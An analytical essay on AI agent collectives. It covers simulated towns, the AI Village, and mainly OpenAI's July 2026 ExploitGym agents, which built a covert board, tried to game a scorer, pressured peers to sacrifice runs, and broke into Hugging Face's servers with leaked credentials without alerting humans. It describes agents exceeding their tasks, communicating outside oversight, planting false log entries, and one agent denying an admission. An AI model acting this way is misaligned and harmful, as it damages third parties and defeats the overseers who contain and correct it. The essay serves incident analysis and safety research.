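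Both headline percentages have limitations. The reviewers asked the models to work out each simulation's purpose, and a model that can do so when asked may not do so while taking part. The models' judgements about steering agreed only moderately with human reviewers' judgements, and the models tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions as steering, so the true share of steered simulations could be lower than 50.6%.

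The objection also applies more to some kinds of simulation than others. The models recognised the purpose of 83.9% of simulations of conformity and peer influence, but only 25% of open-ended agent societies, the category most like Emergence AI's towns. Steering is the more serious problem for those towns, given the advice about punching and Anchor's instructions to create conflict. But all five towns had the same text, so it can't by itself explain why only some became violent.

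*The PIMMUR Principles* applies its standards only to claims about human society, not to studies of how a machine collective itself behaves. The towns are therefore still evidence of what these models did under these instructions, but they don't show that people would do the same or that agents turn violent unprompted. The herd effect is also still relevant to agents on real platforms. The reviewers weakened it by hiding the vote counts, but Moltbook displays them.

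### What stops a group

Agents in a shared story sometimes mend their quarrels on their own. In *Agent Sociodrama*, Qi, Zhang and Yoon (2026) had six models act out five stories in which agents could only speak or stay silent, so the findings don't cover other actions. Their measure of repair was 58.5% in a mild dispute at a hospital ethics review and 39.2% in a more heated story about a party of adventurers, which suggests that conflicts are easier to mend when they start out mild. However, another model rated each agent's mood and relationships after every round, and the software fed the ratings back to the agents, which could have produced part of the pattern.

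An agent can also refuse its part. In the AI Village's egg game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play the saboteur because the others might catch it and bar it from working on the game. The project's organisers had not expected this. The refusal shows that an assigned role doesn't always override an agent's other aims. But the agent refused so that it could keep working, so it might have accepted an equally destructive role that carried no risk of exclusion.

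Dissent helps only if the dissenter is right and the others listen. Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when DeepSeek tried to impose an invented performance measure on another agent. In the egg game, however, a dissenter misled the group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 kept denying the admission, and other agents began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

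Emergence AI's mixed town voted out its two worst offenders, Flora and Mira. These Gemini agents, which had declared themselves romantic partners, were responsible for 216 of the 237 offences. The other residents proposed the expulsion, and Huxiu reports that it passed by four votes to one, with Flora against and Mira in favour. Had Mira opposed it, support would have been 60%, below the required 70%. In a diary entry, Mira described the vote as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

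Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in this town may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. A simpler explanation seems to be that the town lost seven of its ten agents, including the two that had committed 91% of the offences.

Punishment worked less well in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' version of the town. In one study, a penalised agent typically committed its next crime within one game hour. Anchor, the agent that received most of the penalties, treated being reported as more of the conflict its role called for. The threat of punishment would deter someone pursuing a private gain, but it can encourage an agent that is playing a troublemaker.

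A group that runs out of resources stops even if nobody has persuaded its members to. The crime wave in Grok's town ended because all its agents had died. Limiting one kind of act is less reliable. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues capped how many times agents could intimidate one another, the agents in one run reached the cap and started punching instead.

Losing memory can end a plan, but it can also strengthen a false belief. Agents in the AI Village regularly condense their memory files, and Kozobarich found that the summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts about them. During a project on global poverty, the agents offered charities an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automated one. The agents saved this as proof that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people outside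 the project that the charity's teams were using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

People can also step in, although agents may not believe them. The AI Village agents once spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting, and one of them later wrote in the Village's history that they had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Agents that reread that history may discount a correction posted only in the chat, so whoever corrects them should also correct the files.

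## What did OpenAI's agents do together in July 2026?

Unlike the AI Village's organisers, who gave their agents a group chat, OpenAI meant the agents in its July 2026 hacking tests to work alone. But about 1,200 of them built a message board and used it to help one another cheat. Without instructions from any person, about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its production systems.

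*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, alongside a longer technical report.

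### Agents with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a program and a known flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw isn't enough to let an attacker break in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem, which they did not intend. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

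From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated virtual computer. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, called Artifactory. They could see traces of what other agents had fetched there and leave text for them to find, which turned the store into a shared record.

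About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than it applies to its products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

Agents had built such boards before. On 12 May, during a training run, one left a note in the store asking others for a missing file, and the next day other agents began to find such notes. On 27 June, OpenAI's security responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The store went down on 4 July because of the agents' heavy use, and OpenAI deleted the messages when it rebuilt the store.

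The agents that started work after the rebuild therefore found no old messages. They may still have had the habit of looking for a board, because the research model was in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had occasionally rewarded improvised communication, and thinks this made the models more likely to try it again.

### From a request for help to an organisation

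On 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, discovered that it could create folders in the store. About seven hours later, at around 23:00 UTC, having concluded that its task was impossible, it created a folder whose name was a message asking for ideas. A few agents had already started another board elsewhere in the store, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Newcomers often reacted with excitement, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had started the messaging, and thought many agents had discovered it at the same time.

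By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted them automatically.

| Type of message | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming or pausing work | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

About one item in twenty was classified as coordination. The true share is probably higher, because the sorting rules relied on the label at the start of each message, and agents sometimes gave orders in messages labeled as replies.

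Moltbook's agents seldom answered one another, but agents on this board addressed at least 24,778 messages to individual agents. They could do this because agents had names, which they chose themselves, often using a number from their task. A name usually referred to the same agent throughout, so others could ask that agent for help, give it a job or remind it of a promise.

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. It took a similar name, which OpenAI has partly redacted, so Wijk and colleagues call the agent PHASEONE[big]. When it asked for PHASEONE10841's notes, the older agent reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The older agent kept working for at least part of that day, but PHASEONE[big] could now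 continue the research if the older agent's budget ran out.

PHASEONE[big] gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss".

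The organisation seems to have been looser than that. PHASEONE[big] sent close to 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Many agents also chose projects without waiting for an assignment.

Some habits took several attempts to catch on. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one because the main list had grown too long. Wijk and colleagues think it had the idea independently. Later on 10 July, another agent inspected a mailbox that was seven minutes old and copied the design, the first clear case they found of one agent taking the idea from another. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

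### HOLD, VETO and owner

Hundreds of agents sharing files and machines kept interfering with one another's work, so they developed rules. An *owner* was responsible for a shared item or project. Agents used *HOLD* to ask others to pause or leave something alone, *VETO* to block a proposal, and *GO* to give permission to proceed.

In one team, only the owner, agent B, was supposed to write to a shared location. The file there disappeared, and B did not respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that a third agent had once waited a set time before acting in an emergency, so it announced a countdown. Nobody vetoed the plan, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and put its own changes on hold.

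This was coordinated action because D took over when B went missing, and B then changed its plans to fit what D had done. The agents had also begun to treat past cases as precedents.

The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a risky proposal and took the silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed files it had asked others to leave alone. OpenAI quotes a third complaining that another agent was blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

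On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. Nineteen agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so even an unchecked signature could be enough to give an order authority.

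### The check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI had not set up.

Agents had read the published ExploitGym paper, which says that an agent must both capture the flag and use the intended flaw. They inferred that a scoring model would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained each flag. That was a reasonable reading of the paper, but OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag.

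The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag. They thought the scorer would look for the flag's first appearance in the transcript and disqualify the agent, even if the agent later appeared to earn the flag properly. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags. PHASEONE[big] was poisoned, and it organised much of the work on getting round the supposed check.

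That work had three main branches: replacing the target software with an easier version, interfering with the scorer, and altering the agents' own records. Wijk and colleagues believe it accounted for most activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of this work, as many agents hoped that data stored on Hugging Face would show how the scorer operated. By 13 July the agents had found no general way past the scorer, and OpenAI says the work did not improve their scores.

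The belief probably lasted because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that passed with a calculated flag could not tell the others.

The group did correct mistakes that agents could test while they were still running. The agents' virtual computers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, and one agent blamed a shortage of memory. That theory lost support after others reported crashes with plenty of free memory. Another agent predicted when the next wave of crashes would come, and others rejected its theory when the prediction failed. The belief about the scorer was not tested this way, and agents passed it on with their notes. In its handover messages to PHASEONE[big], PHASEONE10841 described the scorer as strict about how an agent obtained its flag.

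### Agents that risked their own tasks

To learn how the scorer worked, some agents set up an automatic message to reach the board after they had submitted their answers. A mistake could make the agent fail its task, and it would never see the result. Other experiments could crash the agent's computer or put its target permanently out of reach. PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent to find others with little budget left and recruit them for these experiments.

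An early volunteer, agent 53927, agreed to try an action that might cause an irreversible crash. It announced the test but never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the test. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, shortly before another agent called for a halt to a different risky experiment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that this experiment made the seven agents stop, but did not confirm it.

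Agents sometimes pressured one another to take part. KAM1196A had promised to try to take down its own target, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and would lose nothing, while the information could save hundreds of others. It ended with "please honor commit". KAM1196A reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues did not establish whether it went through with the attempt.

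An agent the investigators call EARLY[big] had a very large budget left when other agents asked it to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer. It worried about giving up its own chance of success, but agreed after the others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. The investigators found this case late and could not determine what happened next.

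The argument that persuaded both agents was wrong. A poisoned agent already had the flag it needed to pass, so KAM1196A and EARLY[big] each had a successful result to lose. The group was mistaken about the scorer, so the sacrifices seemed to give up almost nothing.

Not every agent was willing to go ahead. Agent 49903 had proposed the automatic messages and prepared an ambitious version for its own submission. Near the end of its run, it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting. The agents that went ahead made modest gains. URI23816B, with technical help from about half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

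### The switch on 11 July

The attack began as a side project on the morning of 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had login details that would give it access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. The next day, agent 38148c found valid, publicly available logins for the site online and shared them on the board. For the rest of 10 July, agents asked for access to private datasets and tried to get around obstacles.

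At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, an agent called 38148c got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it for everyone. MARB051 then abandoned its own project, raised an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board took part at first, and that share rose quickly. Around 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by then most messages were about the attack. JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, divided the work into "lanes" and assigned agents to them.

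JAN183411 also asked the whole group to hold while it prepared to copy data, and at least one agent reasoned that it should respect the hold and wait for a GO. Agents had developed these rules for cheating on a test, and the same rules helped them organise a break-in.

Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. The total of about 700 also includes agents that arrived later. Most had not been ordered to join. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI analyst found that 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

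The 533 agents were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Most agents never used the board, and those that stayed on it were mostly stuck on impossible tasks and had often been cheating for days. The timing doesn't show whether the 533 followed one another or each saw the same opportunity.

Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

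At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down but don't know what it was. The rest continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a day after an alert about activity in its own systems.

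On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator access to the store.

### Refusals, vetoes and silence

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that concluded another was doing something malicious and decided to stay out of it. OpenAI quotes others that walked away, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but gives no total. Since more than 90% of the 533 established agents took part, at most about 50 could have refused, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

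Other agents set limits on what they would do. One could have used its credentials to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to because of the ethical risk. It kept investigating the systems with stolen credentials.

In the clearest case of the group restraining a member, an agent found it could send email from a computer the agents had already broken into. It considered writing politely to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). It asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one obeyed.

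The veto apparently came from 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. Although it was willing to break into a company's computers, it would not deceive a person. The veto worked because the first agent asked before acting and accepted the answer.

The same deference could remove an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, reasoning that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had stopped treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no more right to permit the attack than the first agent did.

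Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human, though in between three and six cases an agent considered it. According to an AI analyst, some agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Those that saw no way did not look for one, even though at least one agent on the board had found a way to send email. Some agents used the board instead. One that saw a private key in a log posted an urgent call for containment there, where only other agents were likely to read it.

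### How reliable the reconstruction is

The public has seen the agents' reasoning only in edited form. Wijk and colleagues collected more than 100 verbatim passages, but OpenAI, to protect its intellectual property, allowed them to publish only thirty. The investigators paraphrased others and marked phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

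Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI analysts based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had the board's approval.

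Wijk and colleagues warn that such summaries may make the agents' motives look better and their coordination more impressive than they were. The stories of sacrifice and teamwork are therefore less certain than the scale of the board, which the investigators could check against the messages. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one, and another six to the agent probably responsible.

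The transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Most of these estimates seem accurate to within minutes, but a few could be off by hours, which makes it harder to tell which of two agents had an idea first. Agents also planted false entries in at least 96 transcripts. The entries that were found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed more careful ones.

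OpenAI's account is not fully independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings and supplied their data. After the incident, OpenAI restricted access to the research model behind most of the activity, and the investigators could not use it. They therefore could not rerun the test without the message board, or tell the agents the truth about the scorer and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

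## Did a shared story or a shared task drive the Hugging Face attack?

Almost every agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face gave a reason related to its own task. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July, and tag every motive each agent expressed.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
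| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favour | 21 |

The tags total 367, an average of between three and four per agent. At least 18 of the 21 agents that wanted to help peers also wanted information about the scorer. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's coordinators, expressed both motives within a few lines of reasoning. It hoped to find hidden logs from earlier agents with its exact task, and noted that with its large budget it "can help broader ecosystem".

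The analyst chose understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they did not check the tags in detail.

A tag shows that an agent wrote a reason down, but it doesn't establish that the reason led the agent to join. An agent that was following its peers might still mention the scorer, because everyone on the board was discussing it. Testing whether a reason mattered would require removing it and seeing whether the agent still joined.

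It is also unclear whether wanting information about the scorer counts as a task motive or a product of the shared story. The agents wanted it because of their false belief about the scorer, which they had been repeating to one another for days. But an agent could have reached the same belief alone, because under its instructions it had to use only the intended flaw and would fail if it used another approach. The tags don't show how many agents took the belief from the board and how many from their instructions or the ExploitGym paper.

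### Pursuit of a passing score

The simplest explanation is that the agents were stuck and looked wherever an answer might be. OpenAI describes agents doing this in training before any collective existed. On 8 May, four days before the first note on the earlier message board, an agent couldn't open the files its spreadsheet task needed, so it tried to exploit the software store to reach the internet. On 13 May, another agent was missing a protein database file and searched Hugging Face for it, using a login token that somebody had exposed online.

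Training sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI told one agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time, for which it received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

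In the July tests, agents were more likely to use the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. We would expect this if they turned to riskier methods after safer ones failed, but longer runs also gave them more time to find the board and be influenced by it.

PHASEONE[big], which had organised much of the earlier work on the scorer, also behaved as if it was pursuing a result. It assigned tasks during the attack partly because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems hosted the ExploitGym targets. It seemed to lose interest when agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

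Some agents helped when they had nothing to gain, which the wish to pass does not explain. An agent called V8SAME had already extracted the real flag from its target when it confirmed to the board that the calculated flags were correct. Other agents set up automatic messages about the scorer to arrive only after the agents themselves had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while urging others to do the work that everyone needed.

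Some agents may have helped peers because they expected to benefit later. OpenAI quotes one that considered inspecting some code for a peer, observed that its own task would not benefit, and added, "Yet collective may yield generic route". But an agent at the end of its run had no later work that could benefit. Many of those agents thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose by helping, but that does not explain why they wanted to help.

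### Cooperation between copies

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the same research model. They may have cooperated because each expected its copies to make the same choice.

Decision theorists usually illustrate this idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who considers only the effects of their own choice will defect. But if they are sure the other player is a copy of them, they can reason that both will make the same choice, which makes cooperating better. This is evidential reasoning, because the player treats their own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

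*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason this way by telling nine models how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Some models treated this figure as the probability that the opponent would match their choice, and assumed that the opponent would otherwise defect. As an invented example, suppose the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. At similarity *b*, cooperating earns 3*b* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better once *b* exceeds one third.

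Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, then returned to defecting at higher levels. Each figure comes from only ten answers.

The effect was also weaker in games with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues' theory suggests why. They call an outcome stable if no player would gain by switching, allowing for the chance that similar players switch too. If every pair in a group of *n* has similarity *b*, a stable outcome can fall short of the best shared outcome by at most

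(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) × the range of possible payoffs

At 95% similarity, this limit is 5% of the range for two agents, 37% for ten and more than 99% for a hundred. Agents in a large group might still cooperate, but with 1,200 agents on the board, similarity would guarantee almost nothing unless it was nearly perfect.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested a different cue by telling a model that it was playing against itself. In their public-goods game, each player received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, each point contributed therefore returned 0.8 points to each player.

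In the first study, Long and Teplica told models either that they faced "another AI agent" or that they faced themselves. The second statement was false because the opponent was a different model. The table shows how this false statement changed the average contribution per round.

| Model | Both players told to put collective welfare first | Both players told to maximise their own payoff |
|---|---|---|
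| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 |

Models with cooperative instructions gave less when they thought they were playing against themselves, while models with selfish instructions gave more. One sentence in the paper describes a fall in both cases, but the paper's figures and conclusion both show a rise under selfish instructions. When both players had only the rules, no model's average changed by more than about half a point.

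Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning, and stopped reminding the models who they were facing. The increases under selfish instructions shrank to about half a point or less for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, and became small decreases for the other two models.

In a third study, each model played against three real copies of itself. Under collective instructions, Sonnet 4 now contributed as much as 2.5 points more when it knew the others were copies of itself. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Under selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed more and Llama 4 contributed less.

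These results are a poor basis for predicting that hundreds of copies would help one another break into a company. Knowing about the copies changed what the models did, but the direction of the change depended on the instructions, the wording and the model. Also, none of the four models took part in the attack.

Models may also keep contributing for reasons unrelated to copies. People's contributions in public-goods games usually decline as they notice others free-riding. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven language models showed that decline. Seven ended the game giving more than at the start, and three ended where they began. For comparison, simulated players who gave only as long as others did cut their contributions from 48% of their points to 7%. The lack of free-riding on OpenAI's board could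 therefore be ordinary behaviour for a language model.

The July transcripts provide another test of the copy explanation, because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If shared identity drove the cooperation, agents on the research model should have helped one another more readily than they helped Sol agents, provided they could tell the two apart.

### Habits from cooperative training

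The investigators found that the activity came from separate agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, one investigator writes that they had expected it to come from one initial agent or some kind of multi-agent test. Cooperation would have been unsurprising in either case, because OpenAI trains its models to divide a task among subagents using an official collaboration tool.

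OpenAI thinks habits from this training carried over anyway. It reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

Training might have taught agents to sacrifice their own results, depending on how OpenAI rewarded them. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their task, so the group can expect one success. If one agent abandons its task to run an experiment that raises the other four agents' chances to 40%, the group can expect 1.6 successes. Training would discourage this sacrifice if each agent were rewarded only for its own answer, but reinforce it if every agent were rewarded for the group's total. A model trained on group rewards could then keep the habit in a test where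 agents don't share a score.

These numbers are invented. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI rewarded groups this way, because the company redacted some details of the research model's training from the investigators' report.

Training to follow instructions could produce similar behaviour without a group reward. A subagent's job is to do whatever the coordinating agent asks, so it may learn to treat requests from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have accepted assignments on the board for this reason.

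The two kinds of training should lead to different patterns of sacrifice. An agent trained on the group's total should volunteer when it expects a large benefit to the group, even if nobody asks, while an agent trained to follow instructions should respond mainly to the request and to pressure from the agent making it. The board has examples of both. Agents began the early experiments on the scorer soon after one of them proposed the idea, and some called their participation altruistic. Later, PHASEONE[big]'s recruiters pressured volunteers. One volunteer, KAM1196A, reasoned that it "should obey collective" but also weighed the value of the information to others, so both habits may have influenced the same agent.

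### Other agents' words and human teamwork

Messages from peers enter the same context as an agent's own reasoning, so the agents may have had trouble telling their own plans from another agent's. A goal in a peer's message would then influence an agent much like a goal in its own notes. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of the four patterns that contributed to the incident.

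Agents often wrote "we" in their reasoning, but this is not evidence that they had merged into a group, because these models seem to write notes to themselves that way. An agent cheating on a software task in training, for example, wrote, "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve."

The AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. This is better evidence for weak boundaries, because the analysts were not members of the board. It suggests that reading a long record of someone else's reasoning can affect GPT-5.6 Sol even when nobody asks it to join in.

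However, the agents could clearly tell themselves apart from one another. PHASEONE[big] chose its name to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841, agents complained when others overwrote their work, and some calculated what they personally stood to lose from an experiment. If weak boundaries played a part, the agents probably knew a message came from someone else but gave it too much authority.

The messages on the board also read like those of a human software team. Agents wrote "congrats" and "goodluck", talked about owners and deadlines, and apologised for false alarms. One agent that had just discovered the "huge distributed agent swarm" immediately wondered which "lane" to join. Imitation is a good explanation for the tone, since human writing is full of such teams and a congratulation in a folder name serves no technical purpose.

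Imitation explains less about what the agents did. They began their messages with "zz" to put them at the top, since the software listed folders in reverse alphabetical order. A group could adopt that habit simply because it worked. And if the models were closely imitating real human groups, we would expect some agents to let others do the work, as people do in public-goods games. But the models might have been imitating the more cooperative teams that people write about.

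### How the shared account changed the task

The agents' shared account of what was happening clearly influenced what they worked on, since they spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. In that account, some agents were clean and others were "poisoned", and this division helped determine which of them took risks.

The effect of the agents' collective identity is less certain. One agent reasoned that it had started with an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This describes a change in its task but doesn't show that the word "swarm" caused the change. The agent could have switched to work on shared tools first and chosen the word afterwards.

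The timing also suggests that a new opportunity, rather than the story, triggered the attack. Agents had been calling themselves a collective since 8 July, but most joined the attack only on the morning of 11 July, after one of them showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers. The collective identity may still have mattered, because it gave agents a reason to publish the method and a group ready to use it.

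### The agent that waited for "GO"

In OpenAI's best example of words changing an agent's conduct, an agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and reasoned that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It continued after a peer posted "GO" with a deadline.

In an AI-assisted essay in his newsletter, Contraptions, Venkatesh Rao quotes the agent's reaction: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" He argues that the agent's interpretation of the situation had changed but its technical options had not, and calls this powerful evidence that language helped control its behaviour.

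The agent's use of the word "authorization" supports this reading. It had objected that nobody had authorised the action, and it treated the message as removing that objection. "GO" could do this only because agents on the board had been using the word to give permission, and it would probably have had less effect on an unrelated web page.

But "GO" was also an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions might obey it without believing in a collective. The deadline may also have pushed the agent to act before it had thought the problem through. Finally, the group used "HOLD" and "GO" to avoid interfering with one another's work, so the agent may have taken "GO" to mean that the others were ready. This last explanation fits the evidence less well, because the agent said it was worried about permission.

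The agent might also have continued without the message. Agents often raised an objection and then dismissed it themselves. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". Since nearly all the established agents joined the attack, one agent going ahead after hesitating is weak evidence that "GO" caused it to continue.

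Someone with access to the model could test this by restoring the agent's context to the moment it paused and running it many times under each of five conditions: no message, the deadline without "GO", and "GO" from a peer, a stranger or the agent's actual operator. If the agent almost always continued without a message, the message had little effect. If it continued only after "GO" from a peer, the authority it gave to other agents on the board was decisive.

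### Were the agents a civilisation?

Commentators disagree about how to describe the attack as well as what caused it. Contraptions discusses *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tells the story as a historical epic. Patel calls PHASEONE10841 "the Philip of Macedon of this second AI civilization", which makes its successor PHASEONE[big] Alexander the Great. He also describes the agents as giddy with excitement and speculates that they experienced what felt to them like a week of frustration.

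The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to this kind of language, according to Contraptions. An agent that writes "OH MY GOD!" has produced text like an excited person's, but this does not establish that it felt anything or experienced time passing. Seth's objection is persuasive, but it leaves the question of motives open, because the word "peer" could affect what an agent does next even if the agent feels no loyalty.

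Contraptions also summarises a criticism by Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer. She argues that we can judge the agents' hacking ability only against the defences they faced, and that OpenAI had put very persistent agents with reduced safeguards into a poorly isolated system. Words such as "rogue" can make badly specified goals in a badly secured environment sound like machines breaking free. Her argument explains well how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but it explains less well why so many unrelated runs shared discoveries and took risks for one another once they had the chance.

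Rao's essay falls between Patel and the sceptics. It compares the agents to James Thurber's Walter Mitty, who turns everyday events into heroic daydreams. The agents took a real cue, the paper's description of scoring, and built an elaborate but false account of their situation around it. Unlike Mitty, they could act on their account before anything corrected it.

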